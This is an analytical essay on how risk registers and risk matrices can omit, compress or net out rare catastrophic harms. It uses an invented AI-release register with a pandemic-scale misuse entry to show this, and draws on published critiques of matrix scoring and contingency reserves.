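# Scoring AI benefits and risks together: what happens to rare catastrophic harms

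## What a risk register is, and three ways a rare catastrophe can drop out of it

A risk register is a list of uncertain events that matter to an organisation. Each entry records the event's likelihood, its consequence, whether good or bad, and the organisation's planned response. Managers in companies, public agencies and construction projects use registers, often kept as spreadsheets, to decide which problems get money and attention.

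An uncertain event is a threat if it would do harm and an opportunity if it would bring a benefit. Registers traditionally listed only threats, but since about 2000 the main risk management standards have counted both as "risk". Some organisations now list both in one register, score them on the same scales, and compare or add the scores.

If a company about to release a powerful AI model follows this practice, its register may list a likely rise in customers' productivity one line above a very unlikely contribution to mass death. The worry is that the unlikely harm is then given no weight. Whether that happens, and whether listing the two together is the cause, depends on how people fill in, score and summarise the register.

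### What goes into a register

Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) set out a typical layout in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, guidance written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that publishes technical standards. Each entry has twelve columns: a number, a category, a status, a description of the risk, its likelihood, its impact, a score that combines the two, a priority, the planned response, the response's type, its cost, and the person responsible for the risk. The guidance is for cybersecurity staff, but little in the layout is specific to computers.

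The description has to set out a sequence of events specific enough to analyse. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, "I'm worried about floods" is too vague, and a usable description is a storm surge that floods the data centre, damages critical file servers and costs the business revenue.

Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within a fixed period, such as a year. Severity is the size of the harm if it does happen. (Many registers have a column for "impact" instead, a word that covers benefits too.) Multiplying the loss by its probability gives what Quinn and colleagues call the exposure, so a one-in-five chance of losing $500 million is an exposure of $100 million. If an analyst does the same for every possible outcome, with gains as positive numbers and losses as negative ones, and adds up the results, the total is the expected value:

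expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each p is a probability and each v the value of the outcome that goes with it. It is an average over many imagined repetitions of the same year. No single year need come anywhere near it.

Often nobody has good numbers to multiply. Quinn and colleagues prefer numerical methods but grant that they are not always possible, and many organisations use words such as "low" and "high" instead. These organisations usually use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Staff find the row and column for an event and read off a score or a colour. A coloured matrix is also called a heat map.

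A curve gives more detail by plotting, for each size of loss, the chance of losing at least that much. Quinn and colleagues show one for an imaginary organisation with roughly a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. The chance shrinks as the loss grows. The far end of the curve, which covers the rarest and most extreme outcomes, is called the tail. Very good outcomes can also have a tail, but catastrophic risk concerns the tail of very bad outcomes.

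Organisations also respond to the threats they face, and this changes the scores. They can avoid a threat, reduce it, pass part of it to someone else (such as an insurer) or accept it. The risk that remains after safeguards is called the residual risk. If a developer trains an AI model to refuse questions about making pathogens, the residual risk includes the risk from people who find a way round the refusal.

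Large organisations keep risk registers at several levels. Departments send theirs to the level above, where risk officers merge similar entries, put them on a common scale and pass on the ones that seem to matter most. Executives at the top may see only a risk profile, which the US Office of Management and Budget defines as "a prioritized inventory of the most significant risks". Quinn and colleagues mention a top-ten list as one possible product. A risk can therefore be in one of the organisation's registers and still never reach the people who decide.

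### How "risk" came to include good outcomes

In everyday English a risk is something bad, and technical standards long defined it that way too. The risk consultant David Hillson (2001) described how that changed in *Effective strategies for exploiting opportunities*. The definitions were purely negative in a Norwegian standard of 1981, a British one of 1996 and a Canadian one of 1997. The Australian and New Zealand standard of 1999 left open whether the effect was good or bad, and two British standards of 2000 explicitly included both opportunities and threats. In December 2000 the Project Management Institute, a professional body, also broadened the definition in its widely used guide for project managers, making a project risk an uncertain event or condition with "a positive or a negative effect on a project objective".

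The change was contentious. Some people wanted "risk" to cover both opportunities and threats, while others wanted "uncertainty" to cover both and "risk" to refer only to harm. Hillson favored the broader meaning of "risk", arguing that threats and opportunities do not differ in kind. Both are uncertain and both can affect a project's goals, so in his view one process can handle both.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then applied the broad meaning beyond projects. Its 2009 vocabulary, which the archival research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, defined risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and an effect as a deviation from the expected, "positive and/or negative". ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general guideline better known as ISO 31000, has the same definition of risk, with a note that the deviation can be "positive, negative or both".

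Even some people who like the two-sided idea criticize the five-word definition. Risk Doctor (2020), a consultancy, objected that the wording makes the effect the risk, so that a delay, an accident or an overspend would count as a risk, when each is what follows if an uncertain event occurs. The distinction matters to anyone filling in a register. "An attacker uses the model's help to build and release a pathogen" is a better entry than "mass casualties" because someone can ask how likely the attack is and what would make it less likely.

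From there the two-sided view reached AI. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, adapts ISO's language by saying that the impacts of AI systems can be good, bad or both, and can result in opportunities or threats. But the same chapter also says that if an AI system poses a catastrophic risk, its makers and users should safely halt work on it and take it out of use "until risks can be sufficiently managed". That passage does not mention how large the benefits are. NIST is now revising the framework.

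An organisation that defines risk to include both opportunities and threats can still keep them in separate registers. It can also keep them in one register and score them on different scales, or use the same scales and never add the scores. Quinn and colleagues note that a shared register may help people discuss a project's benefits and risks together, but they also allow a separate register for opportunities, which often need "a slightly different scale". The US Office of Management and Budget does require federal agencies to identify both opportunities and threats in their risk profiles.

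In practice, at least in 2008, fully equal treatment of threats and opportunities was much rarer than the standards suggest. Hillson (2008), in *Risk management, Maslow, and memetics*, reported that many organisations insisted on a process for threats only, and that those with a combined process usually treated opportunities as an afterthought. He considered this a failing.

ISO 9001, the quality-management standard that more than a million organisations use, has moved the other way in its new edition, published on 16 September 2026. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 9001:2026*, lists among the main changes a clearer distinction between risks and opportunities, with the actions for each considered separately. Marcelo Trevino writes in *The Standard You Stopped Reading In 1996 Just Rewrote Your 2030 Audit*, a column for the medical-device trade, that the 2015 edition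 "blurred" the two and that auditors argued about it for a decade. When the new text was still a final draft, the trade magazine Quality Digest warned that firms with a single combined register would have to change more than its formatting. None of these accounts gives rare catastrophes as the reason for the split, so the split is weak evidence that pairing risks with opportunities hides such catastrophes. ISO 31000 keeps its two-sided definition of risk for now, while an ISO committee reviews a draft of the third edition, *Risk management*.

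### An invented register for an AI release

To see the effect of pairing, suppose a company is deciding whether to release a new AI model and its register has five entries. The register is invented, and its figures were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not to estimate real probabilities or damage. The values include gains and losses to everyone affected, inside or outside the company.

| Event | Chance in a year | Value if it happens | Chance × value |
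|---|---|---|---|
| Customers become more productive | 90% | +$2 billion | +$1.8 billion |
| Medical research goes faster | 30% | +$5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Criminals use the model for fraud | 80% | −$0.5 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| A privacy breach | 20% | −$0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| The model helps someone carry out a pandemic-scale attack | 1 in 10,000 | −$10 trillion | −$1 billion |

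The last column adds up to +$1.8 billion, the expected value of a year with the model on the market.

The entries are assumed to be independent, so one event happening doesn't change the chance of any other. In real life, some events would be linked. A pandemic, for example, would surely disrupt the medical research. Expected values add up the same way whether or not events are linked, but the probability of a particular combination depends on the assumption. With independent entries, a year with both gains and none of the harms has a probability of about 4%.

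On average, 9,999 years out of 10,000 have no attack, and the result in each lies between a loss of $1 billion and a gain of $7 billion. In the remaining year, which is the tail, the loss is about $10 trillion, and both gains together would reduce it only to $9.993 trillion. The −$1 billion in the table is a correct average, but an attack would never cause a loss that small.

### Omitted, compressed or outweighed

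The attack can vanish from the company's view in three quite different ways.

A rare catastrophe can be left off the register because nobody thinks of it. Quinn and colleagues warn of availability bias, the habit of dwelling on threats that people have heard or read about, and a kind of attack that has never happened won't have been in the news. A rule can also keep a catastrophe out. Organisations may set a minimum exposure for entry to the register. Under the guidance, many threats will be too small to include, but omissions should not be arbitrary. A minimum exposure should not exclude the attack in the table, because its exposure is larger than that of fraud and privacy breaches combined. The attack would be left out if the company set its cut-off by likelihood alone, or if someone rounded 1 in 10,000 down to zero.

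A rare catastrophe can be compressed, which means the register lists it with a score that doesn't reflect its size. Suppose the company's severity scale has five bands and the top one is "more than $100 million". Fraud, a privacy breach and the attack all fall in that band, although the attack would do 20,000 times as much damage as either of the others. Since all three get the same severity score, the attack gets the lowest overall score because it is the least likely, even though it is the largest exposure. The risk analyst Tony Cox has shown that risk matrices can produce such reversals quite generally.

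Compression can also cause omission. If the company's software accepts no loss above $1 billion, the attack's calculated exposure falls from $1 billion to $100,000. A sensible entry threshold of $1 million then removes it from the register. Anyone who later asks why the entry is missing will find that staff applied the threshold correctly, but to a wrong figure.

The attack can also be outweighed, even when everyone does the measuring properly. Suppose the register lists the attack at its full −$1 billion, and the three threats together come to −$1.5 billion. The company then subtracts these losses from the expected gains of $3.3 billion and reports only the difference, a practice called netting. The board sees +$1.8 billion. If the attack had never been in the register, the board would have seen +$2.8 billion. Both figures are comfortably positive, and a reader can't tell from either one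 that the threats include a catastrophe.

A defender of netting can fairly reply that this is what weighing things up means. If the gains really are larger, a board that knows about the attack and goes ahead has made a decision, right or wrong, and has hidden nothing from itself. That seems correct, but only if the board knows about the attack. A board that receives only the total cannot tell whether "outweighed" means that someone considered the danger and judged that the gains justified it, or only that someone three levels below the board added up the scores.

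A catastrophe can be outweighed only if the register includes opportunities, because a list of threats has nothing to set against the loss. A company that records only threats can still omit the attack or compress it into the same band as a privacy breach.

Pairing threats with opportunities can still contribute to these failures. If we rank the invented register by the size of the last column, ignoring plus and minus signs, the attack comes first among the threats alone but third once the opportunities are added. A summary with room for two entries would then leave it out because of the pairing. A shared scale might do similar damage if staff set its bands to suit ordinary commercial gains. Pairing could conceivably help as well, if discussing what the model is good for prompts someone to ask what else it could do.

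To tell which of the three losses pairing causes or makes worse in a particular case, an assessor can remove the opportunities from the register, change nothing else, and see whether the attack reappears or moves up the list. If it is still missing or still at the bottom, something other than the pairing is at fault.

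## How matrices and heat maps flatten extreme losses

Removing the opportunities from the example register leaves three threats: fraud, the privacy breach and the pandemic-scale attack. If a risk matrix ranks these in the wrong order, the cause can't be the pairing of threats with opportunities.

Suppose the company's matrix has five bands on each axis, numbered from 1 to 5. The likelihood bands are under 1%, 1–10%, 10–40%, 40–75% and over 75%. The severity bands are under $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, $100 million to $1 billion, $1 billion to $10 billion, and $10 billion or more. As is common, staff multiply the two band numbers, so scores run from 1 to 25.

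| Threat | Likelihood band | Severity band | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5 | 3 | 15 | $0.4 billion |
| Privacy breach | 3 | 3 | 9 | $0.1 billion |
| Pandemic-scale attack | 1 | 5 | 5 | $1 billion |

The attack ranks last, although its expected loss is 2.5 times that of fraud and ten times that of the breach. Staff have put every threat in the correct row and column. But if the company sends executives only threats that score 8 or more, they will read about fraud and the breach but not the attack.

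The attack's score also changes little when its estimated loss or probability rises. If the loss were ten times larger, at $100 trillion, the score would still be 5. If the probability rose from 0.01% to 0.9%, the expected loss would be $90 billion, but the score would still be 5. At 9%, the expected loss would be $900 billion a year and the score would be 10, one point more than the privacy breach's. The attack's score would equal fraud's only when the probability reached 10%.

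The matrix flattens extreme losses partly because its top severity band has no upper limit, so losses of $10 billion and $10 trillion both get a 5. The lowest likelihood band can make the attack look too likely, because it groups the attack with events almost a hundred times more likely. Someone who knew only the attack's cell might assume a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. That would overstate the probability a hundredfold and understate the loss a thousandfold, making the expected loss ten times too small.

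Splitting an entry can lower its score further. Suppose an attack had a 4% chance of happening and so scored 10. If staff listed five pathogens separately, each with a 0.8% chance, the register would have five entries scoring 5 and none scoring 10. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes a warning from ISO's standard on assessment techniques that users of a matrix cannot add up several low risks to make a medium one. The usual advice to describe each threat as specifically as possible encourages this kind of splitting.

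### What consistency requires of the colours

Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) is the best-known mathematical critique of matrices. Cox used the term "range compression" to describe how a matrix can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than a tenth.

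Cox also worked out what a matrix would have to do to be minimally trustworthy. A 2009 blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, goes through the argument step by step. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the size of a risk is one multiplied by the other. Cox then sets three conditions:

- Every event in a red cell has a larger expected loss than every event in a green cell. He calls this weak consistency.
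- A line that slopes upward from a green cell to a red one has to cross a cell of some other colour on the way. This is betweenness, and it stops a slight worsening from turning green straight into red.
- Events with equal expected losses should have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so the condition, consistent colouring, applies only to the extreme colours. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image.

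The whole bottom row and left-hand column must therefore be green, and no cell in the next row or column can be red. A three-by-three matrix can be coloured in only one way, with one red cell in the top right corner, five green cells along the left and bottom edges, and three yellow cells between them.

That colouring helps to explain why matrices can reliably rank so few pairs of hazards. Only a red hazard and a green one are certain to be in the right order, because the risks in yellow overlap with those in both other colours. If hazards fall evenly across the three-by-three grid, the chance that one of a pair lands in red and the other in green is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%.

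Rare catastrophes sit in the bottom row, which can't have a red cell without breaking weak consistency. Suppose the bottom right cell of the three-by-three grid were red. That cell includes an event with a probability of 0.01 and the maximum severity of 1, so its expected loss is 0.01. The green cell in the bottom left corner includes an event with a probability of 0.3 and a severity of 0.3, so its expected loss is 0.09. The event in the red cell would have one-ninth the expected loss of the event in the green cell. Narrower bands don't help, because the bottom band always runs down to zero.

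A company that wants its colours to track expected loss must therefore colour the rare catastrophe green. This is more reasonable than it sounds on Cox's scale, because the worst possible loss counts as 1, so nothing in the bottom row of a grid with five equal bands can have an expected loss above 0.2.

The company's matrix, however, has no worst possible loss, so its cell for rare and extreme events includes expected losses from nearly zero up to any size. The cell can't be red, for the reason just given. It also can't be green, because it includes the version of the attack with an expected loss of $90 billion, while the reddest cell includes an 80% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of only $8 billion. Weak consistency therefore leaves only yellow, however large the loss becomes.

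### When a matrix does worse than a coin toss

Cox wrote that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse hazards tend to be rarer. In such cases, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this correlation in many if not most uses of a matrix, because safety measures have already made the most serious hazards rarer.

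Cox's demonstration uses a two-by-two matrix of frequency and severity. Hazards that are low on both scales are rated low, those that are high on both are rated high, and the rest are rated medium. He supposes that each hazard's frequency equals a constant minus its severity. If the constant is 0.75 and the boundary between low and high is 0.5, a hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, so it is rated low with an expected loss of 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15, so it is rated medium although its expected loss is smaller, at 0.09. The matrix misorders every pair of low and medium hazards that fits this formula, so it does worse than random guessing, which would get half of them right.

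In that example, though, the matrix overrates the severe, rare hazard and misses the middling one. The same is true of Cox's fuel-leak case, which Krisper (2021) reproduces in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, the ten-pound leak would arguably get the higher rating, because both leaks are in the top frequency band and ten pounds is more than an ounce. But the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. Cox therefore proved that matrices can rank risks in the wrong order, but this doesn't quite prove that they hide catastrophes.

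Krisper's own example ranks the smaller loss higher. A car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-point scales the car scores 6 and the plane 4, although the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car 26. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, which seems to be a slip.) His top severity band begins at 10 litres, so the other 90 litres of each plane leak don't raise its score. A severity ceiling biases a matrix against extreme losses in particular, and the bias grows as losses rise further above the top band's threshold.

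### Blowouts that rank last

The oil industry has relied heavily on matrices and has also had a catastrophe far beyond their usual scale. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, examined 30 papers from the Society of Petroleum Engineers that recommended matrices as good practice and showed them in use. They built their main example on a published assessment of a drilling hazard, with six bands on each side:

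| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 20 |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | 15 |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 12 |

The matrix ranks the blowout last, although its expected loss is the largest of the three. To compare expected losses, Thomas and colleagues needed a figure for the open-ended band and assumed $50 million. With the midpoints of the other two bands, the expected losses are $1.2 million for the lost fluid, $1.25 million for the loss of well control and $2.5 million for the blowout. The $50 million assumption is conservative. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), which summarizes the research, notes that such a matrix treats a $20 million loss and a $50 billion loss alike, and $50 billion is roughly the scale of BP's losses from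 the Macondo blowout. At that size, the blowout's expected loss would be $2.5 billion, but its score would still be 12.

All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, an event in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than anything in red. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a 5% chance of losing $250 million, which falls in a yellow cell and has an expected loss of $12.5 million. The largest expected loss among their red examples is $11.25 million.

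They also found that the ranking can depend on whether 1 marks the most or the least serious end of the scale. Most of the papers gave higher numbers to more serious bands, but five did the opposite, so that a low score meant a serious risk. In the drilling example, switching conventions moves the blowout from last place to first. If the AI company switched to using low scores for serious risks, fraud would score 3, the attack 5 and the breach 9. The attack would move above the privacy breach even though nobody had changed their assessment of either.

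Thomas and colleagues measured the distortion with the "lie factor", a measure from the study of misleading graphs. They divided the proportional change in the real quantity by the proportional change in the score. In the drilling matrix, moving from the third severity band to the fourth raises the typical loss from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%, while the score rises by a third, so the lie factor is 11.4. Among nine published matrices with enough data to calculate it, the average lie factor for severity ranged from 1 to 745. These figures understate the distortion because they exclude the open-ended top bands, which would have made the factor infinite. In the example register, the loss grows 20,000-fold from fraud to the attack while the severity score rises from 3 to 5, giving a lie factor of about 30,000.

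Thomas and colleagues conclude that nobody should use risk matrices for decisions of any consequence, and they knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. But they chose papers that promoted the method and did not study what companies did with the matrices, such as whether any driller neglected the risk of a blowout because it scored 12. Rig workers presumably know that blowouts are serious, whatever the score. An AI developer's staff may have much less feel for a kind of attack that has never happened, so they may rely on the score more.

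Matrices that add likelihood and severity instead of multiplying them can have the same problem. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes a US Army matrix whose published scores fit a weighted sum, 0.4 times the likelihood number plus 0.6 times the severity number. Although severity counts for more than likelihood, a catastrophic event that will "almost never" happen scores 2.8, the same as a "marginal" event that is "highly likely". With these weights, fraud in the example register scores 3.8, the attack 3.4 and the breach 3.0.

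Krisper lists 24 problems with matrices, and several of them matter most for extreme losses. The band numbers are ordinal. A 5 is worse than a 3, but not by any particular amount, so multiplying two such numbers has no defined meaning. Some organisations number their bands from zero, so any threat in the lowest band on either scale scores zero. With bands from 0 to 4, fraud scores 8, the breach scores 4, and the attack scores 0 × 4 = 0.

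A matrix also hides uncertainty. One expert might put the chance of the attack at 1 in 200 and another at 1 in a million, a 5,000-fold difference that would matter a great deal to the decision. Both estimates fall in the company's lowest band, so the register would show the same likelihood rating for each.

### Testing the repairs

Defenders of matrices accept most of these criticisms. The risk consultant Julian Talbot says Cox's points are true but that most apply only when people use a matrix on its own. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, describes a matrix as a quick way to sort threats into rough groups and get people talking. He argues that any threat in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it comes third or fourth. That is reasonable for threats that make the list, but a score of 5 out of 25 could easily keep the attack off it.

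Talbot's advice to rate the worst credible scenario, not the worst case, might also make the problem worse. In his example, a slip on a wet kitchen floor could kill someone, but a bruise or a sprain is more believable. An assessor who applied this advice to a vague entry such as "misuse of the model" might dismiss a pandemic as far-fetched and rate the entry on fraud. Talbot also suggests giving minor injury, major injury and death separate entries, which would avoid this. But the example register already lists fraud and the attack separately, and the attack still ranks last.

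A more promising repair is a logarithmic scale, in which each band covers values some fixed multiple, often ten, of those in the band below. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that logarithmic axes are better at telling hazards apart when their sizes differ enormously. They also give a reason to add the band numbers, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

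log (probability × loss) = log (probability) + log (loss)

If every band is ten times the last, one extra point in the sum stands for roughly ten times the expected loss.

The company's severity bands are already logarithmic, apart from the open ends, but they stop at $10 billion. Adding three more tenfold bands would extend them to $10 trillion and bring the total to eight. The likelihood bands could become 10–100%, 1–10%, 0.1–1%, 0.01–0.1% and under 0.01%. The table below shows the effect of each change alone and of both together.

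| Version of the matrix | Fraud | Breach | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bands, multiply | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Original bands, add | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Eight severity bands, multiply | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Eight severity bands, add | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Tenfold likelihood bands, multiply | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Tenfold likelihood bands, add | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Both changes, add | 8 | 8 | 10 |

In this table, raising the severity ceiling to eight bands puts the attack first if staff add the numbers but last if they multiply them, although Talbot says the two methods give the same results for setting priorities. Logarithmic likelihood bands without the higher ceiling leave the attack at the bottom either way.

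Better likelihood bands do help the score reflect changes in probability. With both changes, a rise in the attack's probability from 0.01% to 0.9% lifts its score from 10 to 11. That is still a small rise for a 90-fold increase in probability, and fraud and the breach now tie although one has four times the expected loss of the other. Tenfold bands cause this kind of coarseness. In an example from the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, British guidance for military equipment, one cell covers chances between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year and harm equivalent to between one and ten deaths. The highest expected harm in that cell is a hundred times the lowest.

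The improved matrix can also exaggerate the risk of rare events. If the chance of the attack were one in a million, its expected loss would be $10 million, below fraud's $400 million. But its score would be 9, still above fraud's, because the lowest likelihood band has no lower limit. The company could add more bands there too, but people seem to find even ordinary matrices hard to read. In a study by the Winton Centre, a risk communication group at Cambridge, members of the public got only 7 of 18 comparisons right.

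Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix with logarithmic bands on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Likelihood and severity had a correlation of −0.81, and Cox had predicted ranking errors when the two are negatively correlated. Every yellow infection still had a higher calculated risk than every green one, although the risks within green varied a thousandfold. The researchers could produce one of Cox's reversals only by adding invented data points. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that nobody should abandon matrices wholesale.

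That is good evidence about the middle of a scale but not about the top, because the calculation took its severity figures from the bands themselves. The top band covers anything from a death to harm to a large number of patients, and the calculation counted every case in it as 100,000. It would therefore have understated a disaster beyond the top of the scale, just as the matrix would.

Talbot (2020) proposes a different repair, which sets the top of the severity scale at the loss that would destroy the organisation and expresses all other losses as percentages of it. He shows why some such change is needed with five invented risks that all rate as medium on a typical matrix, although their expected losses range from $9,000 to $10 million. He then redraws the matrix for an organisation that a $10 billion loss would destroy, and sets thresholds for each colour. Expected losses in the new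 matrix's medium cells range only from $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion.

Suppose a $10 billion loss would also put the AI company out of business. The attack would then count as a total loss, the same as a $10 billion lawsuit, and any harm beyond $10 billion would not be counted. At a 1 in 10,000 chance, the attack's expected loss would be $1 million, compared with $400 million for fraud. The cap makes some sense for the owners, who can't lose more than the company. But the example register counts losses to everyone, and most victims of a pandemic would not be shareholders.

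The company could instead treat $10 trillion as the point of ruin. If it divided that sum into five equal severity bands and multiplied severity by likelihood as before, fraud and the attack would tie at 5, and the breach would score 3. But the lowest band would cover every loss below $2 trillion, so the matrix would be useless for almost every other risk the company manages. Anchoring the scale on ruin seems to work for catastrophic harms only if the ruin is society's and the bands below it are logarithmic.

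A blunter option is to make the whole top severity band red, however unlikely the event. The attack becomes red, but so does a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $10 billion, which has an expected loss of $10. This breaks weak consistency, so the rule is wrong if red is supposed to mean a large expected loss. But if red means that a senior person has to read the entry, the drawback is some unnecessary reading.

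Some risk matrices overstate rare catastrophes, which can waste money when a red rating triggers spending. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a conference paper on safety studies of industrial plants, reports that some corporate matrices are too strict on severe but unlikely accidents and can lead companies to demand safeguards they may not need. Because a matrix can be designed to be too strict or too lenient on such accidents, a company that has never checked its own can't assume that a low score means a small risk.

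Cox himself advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them, rather than abandoning them. In a passage that Talbot quotes, he wrote that they were "too widespread (and convenient) to make cessation of use an attractive option". For the attack, it would be enough to explain that the estimated loss is a thousand times the bottom of the top band and that the expected loss is the largest of the three. Anyone who read that beside the score of 5 could correct the ranking. But the explanation would have to appear with the score, and heat maps don't usually have a place for it. Talbot shows a heat map that conveys at least 15 facts about each risk, including how confident the assessors are and whether the event has happened before, but not the size of a loss that goes beyond the top band.

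## What happens when opportunities are scored beside threats

The company's matrix ranks the pandemic-scale attack last even when the register lists only threats. To see what pairing adds, we can score the two opportunities on the same bands. Higher productivity has a 90% chance and is worth $2 billion, so it scores 5 × 4 = 20. Faster medical research has a 30% chance and is worth $5 billion, so it scores 3 × 4 = 12. In the table, opportunities have a plus sign and threats a minus sign.

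| Entry | Score | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|
| Customers become more productive | +20 | +$1.8 billion |
| Fraud | −15 | −$0.4 billion |
| Medical research goes faster | +12 | +$1.5 billion |
| Privacy breach | −9 | −$0.1 billion |
| Pandemic-scale attack | −5 | −$1 billion |
| Total | +3 | +$1.8 billion |

With a table like this, the company can list the entries side by side, rank them together to decide which get attention, or add them into one total. Only adding is netting, and the three uses have quite different effects on how the company treats the attack.

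### Listing, ranking and adding

Listing opportunities and threats in one register does the least damage, because the 20 points for productivity don't reduce the attack's 5 points, and anyone who reads the whole register will see the attack. The benefits might still make the attack seem less dangerous to a reader, but its score would stay the same.

The attack ranks last under the crude scoring with or without the opportunities, but including them can push it off a short list. A list of the top three threats would include the attack, since there are only three. A list of the top three entries of either kind would have productivity, fraud and medical research. If staff ranked all five by expected value instead, the attack would come third and stay on the list. So in this case the attack drops off only when staff rank opportunities and threats together and use the crude scoring.

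The opportunities score 32 points and the threats score 29, so the register's total is +3. The attack accounts for 5 of the 61 points, or 8%, but for 21% of the expected gains and losses when we ignore their signs. A board can't tell from either +3 or +$1.8 billion that the register includes the attack. A company whose only entry was a 30% chance of gaining $5 million would also have a total of +3.

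The total score also barely changes as the attack becomes more likely. If the attack's probability rose from 0.01% to 0.9%, the expected value of the release would fall from +$1.8 billion to −$87 billion, but the score would still be +3. The expected value turns negative at a probability of about 0.03%, while the score doesn't turn negative until 1%.

The total does change with how staff divide up the entries. Suppose they replace the productivity entry with five entries for five industries, each with a 90% chance of gaining $400 million. Each scores 15, and the total rises to +58. If they instead split the attack entry into five, one for each of five pathogens, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance, each still scores 5 and the total falls to −17. The model is the same in both cases. Expected values don't have this problem, because the five parts add up to the original entry.

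The defence of netting as a way of weighing things up therefore works for expected values but not for matrix scores.

### The mirrored matrix

Project managers often plot opportunities on a second matrix beside the first, with its horizontal axis reversed. Likelihood runs up the side of both. From left to right, the severity of threats rises from very low to very high, and then the size of opportunities falls from very high to very low, so the biggest threats and the biggest opportunities meet in the middle. In the company's version, the attack would be in the bottom row, just left of the centre line.

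A mirrored matrix lists and ranks the entries without adding them up. Its weakness is that both halves usually have the same scale. Verbraeck, Bosch-Rekveldt and colleagues (2023), in *The Asymmetry between Threats and Opportunities in Risk Management*, question this, arguing that a project's possible gains are much smaller than its possible losses. They write that "perhaps there is no chance that a project can go terribly right", and wonder whether very rare, very severe events have any counterpart among opportunities.

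A shared scale can lower the attack's score relative to other entries if staff choose the bands to suit the gains. The company's largest gain is $5 billion, so none of its opportunities reach the band for $10 billion or more. Staff might reasonably lower every boundary tenfold, so that the top band began at $1 billion. Every other entry's score would then rise, with fraud going from 15 to 20 and medical research from 12 to 15, but the attack would stay at 5 because it was already in the top band.

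AI may be an exception to the rule that benefits are never as extreme as the worst harms. If staff thought the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing a medical advance worth $10 trillion, they would score it +5 and place it directly opposite the attack on the mirrored matrix, where a reader could see both. But if staff added up either the scores or the expected values, the two would cancel exactly, and the board would get the same total as if neither were possible.

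### Setting a reserve by adding up the register

Project managers add up the risks in a register to decide how much money to set aside. The money for known risks is called the contingency reserve. *A model to develop and use risk contingency reserve* (Shrivastava, 2014) recommends multiplying the probability of each risk by its cost and adding up the results. A 60% chance of losing $10,000 adds $6,000 to the reserve. A project with two risks that have expected losses of $10,000 each and three that have expected losses of $11,000 each needs a reserve of $53,000.

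All of Shrivastava's examples are threats, but some project managers learn to include opportunities in the same sum. *5.2 Expected Monetary Value & Decision Trees*, a study guide for a risk management exam updated in June 2026, gives threats a minus sign and opportunities a plus sign so that candidates can add them together. It describes the total for a risk register as a basis for sizing the reserve. If Shrivastava's project also had a 50% chance of saving $40,000, its reserve would fall by $20,000 to $33,000.

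For the example register, a reserve based on threats alone would be $1.5 billion. That would pay for fraud and a privacy breach in the same year, with $500 million left over. With the opportunities included, the total is positive, so the company would set aside nothing. It would then have no reserve to cover its losses in the roughly 6% of years when fraud or a breach happens and neither gain does.

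Netting makes much less difference to the company's protection against the attack, because $1.5 billion would cover only 0.015% of the damage. Shrivastava compares a reserve to an insurance pool and says it works best with many risks of varied probability. One loss far larger than the rest can empty the reserve.

Adding up expected costs can leave a reserve too small even for ordinary projects. *Project Risk Costs*, an article in the Journal of Management in Engineering, compares this method with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer plays out a project thousands of times with random outcomes. Based on thousands of randomly generated models and models of 271 real projects, it concludes that the true cost could be up to three times higher than the simple total. But simulation can miss rare events. If the company simulated 10,000 years, there would be a 37% chance that the attack never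 occurred.

In Hatfield and Hillson's debate *Danger ahead?* (2008), the project management writer Michael Hatfield argued that upside risks offset only part of a larger body of possible harms. He said a project that needed no contingency reserve because the two balanced would be "very rare". By that standard the example register is rare, because its opportunities outweigh its threats. But Hatfield was discussing savings against an existing budget, where the plan already assumes the project's main benefits. The company's register counts everything the release might achieve, so its positive side is much bigger.

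### Hopkinson's paradox

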